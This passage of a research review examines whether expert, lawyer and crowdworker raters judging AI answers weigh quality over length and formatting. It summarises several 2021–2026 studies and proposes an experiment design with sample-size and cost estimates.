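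*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Expertise may not explain all of this gap. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs in the whole dataset, so another two experts would probably have contradicted them on some of the 2,885.

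Both groups put the six models in the same order. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, so Jha warns that a longer ranking would be less stable. If the models' win rates were evenly spaced over the same range, the switch would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time and of a twenty-model ranking almost always.

Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. AI judges tend to favor long answers, so the gap could arise if crowdworkers favor them more than experts do, but Jha did not measure either group's preference for length or formatting. Jha suggests another untested explanation, that developers trained these judges on choices by paid crowdworkers.

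MultiPref would allow a better test because it contains the answers, the time raters took and separate judgments of truthfulness. A researcher could use it to estimate how much weight each group of raters gives to length and formatting when judging the same pairs of answers. To measure how much weight they give to correctness, someone other than the raters would still have to check the answers.

### Expert categories in arenas

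In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models, with style control applied to both. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were five points apart in the general ranking, so each would win about half of their contests. In the expert ranking, Claude led by 105 points, enough to win about 65%. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to do better with experts than with general users.

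These shifts suggest that something besides presentation separates the two rankings, because style control had already removed the average effect of length and formatting. They do not show that experts care less about presentation, since LMArena did not publish separate style weights for the expert votes. The prompts also differ, so a model that is good at hard questions would rise in the expert ranking even if the voters read no more closely than anyone else.

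Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed about 108,000 comparisons from Scale AI's arena and took each user's profession from their résumé. Adding profession to a formula that already controlled for style improved its predictions, even after the researchers accounted for topic. The improvement is statistically clear but small. By a rough calculation from the published test, knowing the user's profession changes the expected result of a typical comparison by about two percentage points.

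For coding questions, software engineers ranked the Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. But engineers also asked different questions, with more about infrastructure and security and fewer about AI models and spreadsheets. The gap between professionals and the public was wider in medicine, where 61% of health professionals' questions in their own field counted as highly difficult. Gu and colleagues report only differences in model scores, though they could also have estimated the weights of length and formatting separately for each profession.

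A fairer test would give raters of varying knowledge the same kind of question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) raised raters' expertise in steps. It first assigned questions at random, then let experts pick questions close to their field, and finally had each expert write five questions on a topic they knew intimately. When it moved from random to chosen questions, it also replaced one overall verdict with ratings on separate criteria, so more than the raters' knowledge changed.

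Expert rankings can also look more reliable for reasons unrelated to how careful the raters are. MIT's *Study* (2026) reports that removing 2 of about 57,000 votes changed the top model in one crowdsourced ranking, while it took removing 83 of 2,575 votes to change it in a ranking by expert annotators. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the two leading models, so careful experts would also produce a fragile ranking if those models were nearly equal.

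In Surge AI's ranking, Antidote, specialists judge answers to questions from their own past work and may spend hours on one response. In one example, raters with a background in pharmacology opened an answer's citations and found that the papers had nothing to do with its claims. Search Arena's voters had rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. Surge AI chose the example to promote its product and reports no cue weights. Antidote also changes the raters' knowledge, time, stakes and questions together, so a different ranking would not show which change mattered.

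### Lawyers and longer documents

The best evidence on experts and length comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about a merger. They could skip tasks outside their expertise. The researchers had told the model to write each answer at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of analysis, precision and judgment. The lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended level 66.9% of the time.

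The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. To separate level from length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same number of words it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000.

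The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. In the terms of the interaction test, the quality difference and the length difference worked together in the original pairs and against each other in the new ones:

a·Δquality + b·Δlength = 0.86 (a 70.3% win rate)

a·Δquality − b·Δlength = −0.25 (a 43.7% win rate)

Solving the equations gives 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length, so length counted for nearly twice as much. Yang and colleagues used percentage points instead and similarly attribute about 66% of the original advantage to length.

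This calculation assumes that the rewriting changed only the length. A longer answer may include useful analysis that the short one lacked, and nobody checked the rewritten answers for errors. The intended quality gap may also have been small, since an AI judge preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69 times out of 100. The result shows that length can outweigh an intended difference in quality even for specialists, but it doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong to be influenced by length.

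The lawyers also seem to have read quickly. The researchers encouraged them to spend at most 20 minutes on a comparison, but the median was 1.92 minutes, in which an average person reads about 460 words. In half the comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Each lawyer saw the same three answers across three comparisons, so some reading carried over. Still, many probably skimmed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect heuristics such as favoring the longer answer. That would fit the elaboration likelihood model if the lawyers were able to scrutinize the answers but had little motivation to.

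The same lawyers also scored answers on a detailed checklist, which took a median of 4.73 minutes per answer. The higher-level answer received the better score only 54.2% of the time. This apparent decline in judgment with more effort is hard to interpret because quality and length were almost inseparable in the original answers, so a lawyer who simply preferred the longer answer would have seemed nearly perfect. The checklist may have made lawyers rely less on length, or it may have missed the qualities that the researchers varied. Repeating the length reversal with the checklist would help distinguish these explanations.

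### More work for each judgment

An annotator who has to point to the faults in an answer may read it more closely. In the timing study by CH-Wang and colleagues, a plain choice took 419 seconds, and marking passages and giving a reason for each mark added only 36. The main results do not include a comparison of the choices made with and without marking, so they don't show whether marking led to better judgments.

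CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking passages adds little time because raters making a plain choice already have to read carefully and form reasons, even if they don't report them. That may be true, but annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, with only about 3.5 seconds of extra time per passage. They must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by marking as they read instead of going back over the text.

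Marks could still be useful for measuring scrutiny. An annotator who marks a wrong date planted by a researcher has found the error, whereas a vote for the correct answer could have come from its layout. An unmarked error is weaker evidence about scrutiny, since the annotators seldom marked exactly the same passages. Asking for marks before the choice also avoids relying on reasons written afterwards, which Wu's participants readily gave for answers they had rejected.

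Tools can help people check claims, but a persuasive tool can also mislead them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people who read a model's explanation checked claims faster than people who read retrieved passages, and about as accurately overall. But they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Giving people both was not clearly better than giving them the passages alone. The experiment compared accuracy and did not vary the length or formatting of the explanations or passages.

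### Paying for accuracy

Companies could pay annotators more for good work, but they cannot see how carefully someone read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as a problem of contract design. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a share p of careful raters would choose answer A, the annotator chooses it with probability

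η·p + (1 − η)/2

If a careful annotator chooses answer A 80% of the time (p = 0.8), one who is careful half the time and otherwise guesses at random chooses it 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues propose estimating how often annotators are careful (η) from how consistent they are with themselves, because comparing them with an expert is a poor check when people have legitimately different tastes.

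They then compare two kinds of contract with an ideal one in which the company can observe quality directly. One pays a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to measured quality. With four times as many checked judgments, the company's loss relative to the ideal falls to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about half under the fixed bonus.

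The coin flip is the weak point for this question. A careless rater who always picks the longer answer would pass a self-consistency check more easily than one who hesitates between two good answers. Checking against experts would not help if the experts like long answers as much as the lawyers did. To reward scrutiny, a company would have to base part of the pay on pairs where the better-looking answer contains a known error.

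Wen and colleagues paid judges more for correct verdicts, but the judges still approved many wrong answers. Everyone in the study had the same pay scheme, so we can't tell from it whether the bonus helped.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers studying AI advice have varied effort more directly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to improve meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves before seeing it, wait for it, or ask for it. These three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

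Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people with a high need for cognition benefited more than others. A company that made its annotators decide first might therefore mainly improve the judgments of those who already enjoy thinking, while the others might dislike the process.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted a wrong answer. This account is close to the idea of a sufficiency threshold, since people stop checking when more certainty is not worth the effort.

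Anyone can check a path through a maze by tracing it, so the maze results are weak evidence about errors that only a specialist could spot. Both studies measured whether people accepted wrong advice, but did not vary how the advice looked. They support the prediction that effort increases the influence of quality, but do not test whether it reduces the influence of length or formatting.

Raters comparing two answers could do the equivalent of deciding first by writing down what a correct answer must contain before reading either one. Antidote's specialists may do something similar without instruction, because they often already know how the problem in their question turned out.

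### Experts may have good reasons to like structure

If doctors preferred well-formatted answers as much as lay raters do, that would not show that they had failed to scrutinize the answers, because formatting can be useful to experts. Headings, for example, help a lawyer find one clause in a long memo. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience helped the researchers adjust the formatting to match what senior lawyers expect, and the checklists award points for structure and style as well as substance.

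The abstract of *Diverging Preferences* lists response style as one of four broad sources of disagreement between annotators, alongside refusals, unclear tasks and errors. Careful raters can therefore disagree about style without either being wrong. Conversely, experts may dislike long answers because they are busy, not because they judge quality better.

Researchers should compare expert and lay raters on pairs where the better answer has plainer formatting. In an invented example, both groups give formatting a weight of 0.5, but experts give quality a weight of 2 and lay raters give it 0.5. Experts would then choose the better answer 82% of the time and lay raters 50%.

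Researchers could learn more by comparing useful formatting, such as headings that help a reader find things in a long answer, with decoration, such as bold type on randomly chosen phrases. Raters who reward both equally are more likely to be responding to how an answer looks.

### The missing experiment

The table shows what the main comparisons varied and whether they measured the two weights.

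| Comparison | What varied | Weight of quality | Weight of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, MultiPref | Experts or crowdworkers | No, only agreement | No |
| LMArena, Arena Expert | Voters and their prompts | No, only rankings | Adjusted for, but not compared |
| Gu and colleagues | Profession and questions | No, only model scores | Adjusted for, but not compared |
| Yang and colleagues | Which answer was longer | Approximately, for lawyers only | Length, for lawyers only |
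| CH-Wang and colleagues | Marking or a plain choice | No, only time | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues | When people saw the advice | Only acceptance of wrong advice | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Cost of checking and money | Only acceptance of wrong advice | No |

A full interaction test would vary quality, formatting, time and expertise independently. It could work as follows:

1. Collect several hundred medical and legal questions, each with a correct answer and one containing an error that a model actually made. Choose the errors at random, including ones that are hard to spot.
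2. Make a plain and a formatted version of every answer, with the same words. In half the comparisons the correct answer has the formatting, and in the other half the wrong one does.
3. Have doctors and lawyers judge questions from both fields. Everyone is then an expert on half the questions, so differences in general education or diligence cannot pass for expertise.
4. Randomly give each comparison either a 60-second limit or no limit, so that every rater works under both conditions.

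The required sample size depends on which change researchers want to detect. The estimates below assume an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, half the comparisons in each time condition, and a correct answer that wins about 70% of the time. They ignore differences between raters and questions, which would raise the required sample size somewhat.

| Effect of removing the time limit | Comparisons needed |
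|---|---|
| The correct answer wins 70% of the time instead of 60% | About 800 |
| A length effect as large as the lawyers' falls by half | About 1,900 |
| A formatting effect that raises the odds of winning by 19% falls by half | About 20,000 |

The 19% is Zilinskas and colleagues' estimate for bold text after accounting for other formatting. A stronger contrast between the plain and formatted versions would require fewer comparisons. An experiment with 2,000 comparisons could easily show that extra time makes raters give more weight to correctness, but would usually miss a decline in the weight they give to formatting. Failing to detect that decline would not show that scrutiny has no effect on the influence of formatting.

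About 500 raters judging 40 pairs each could make 20,000 comparisons. If the untimed comparisons took 419 seconds each, the work would take about 1,300 hours. At the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues assumed for most of their lawyers, it would cost about $165,000.

Time and expertise should also reinforce each other, because scrutiny requires both. Extra time should help a doctor catch wrong doses much more than it helps a lawyer checking the same answers. Testing whether the weight raters give to formatting follows this pattern would take about 80,000 comparisons, four times as many as measuring a single effect, because researchers would be comparing the effect of extra time on experts with its effect on non-experts.
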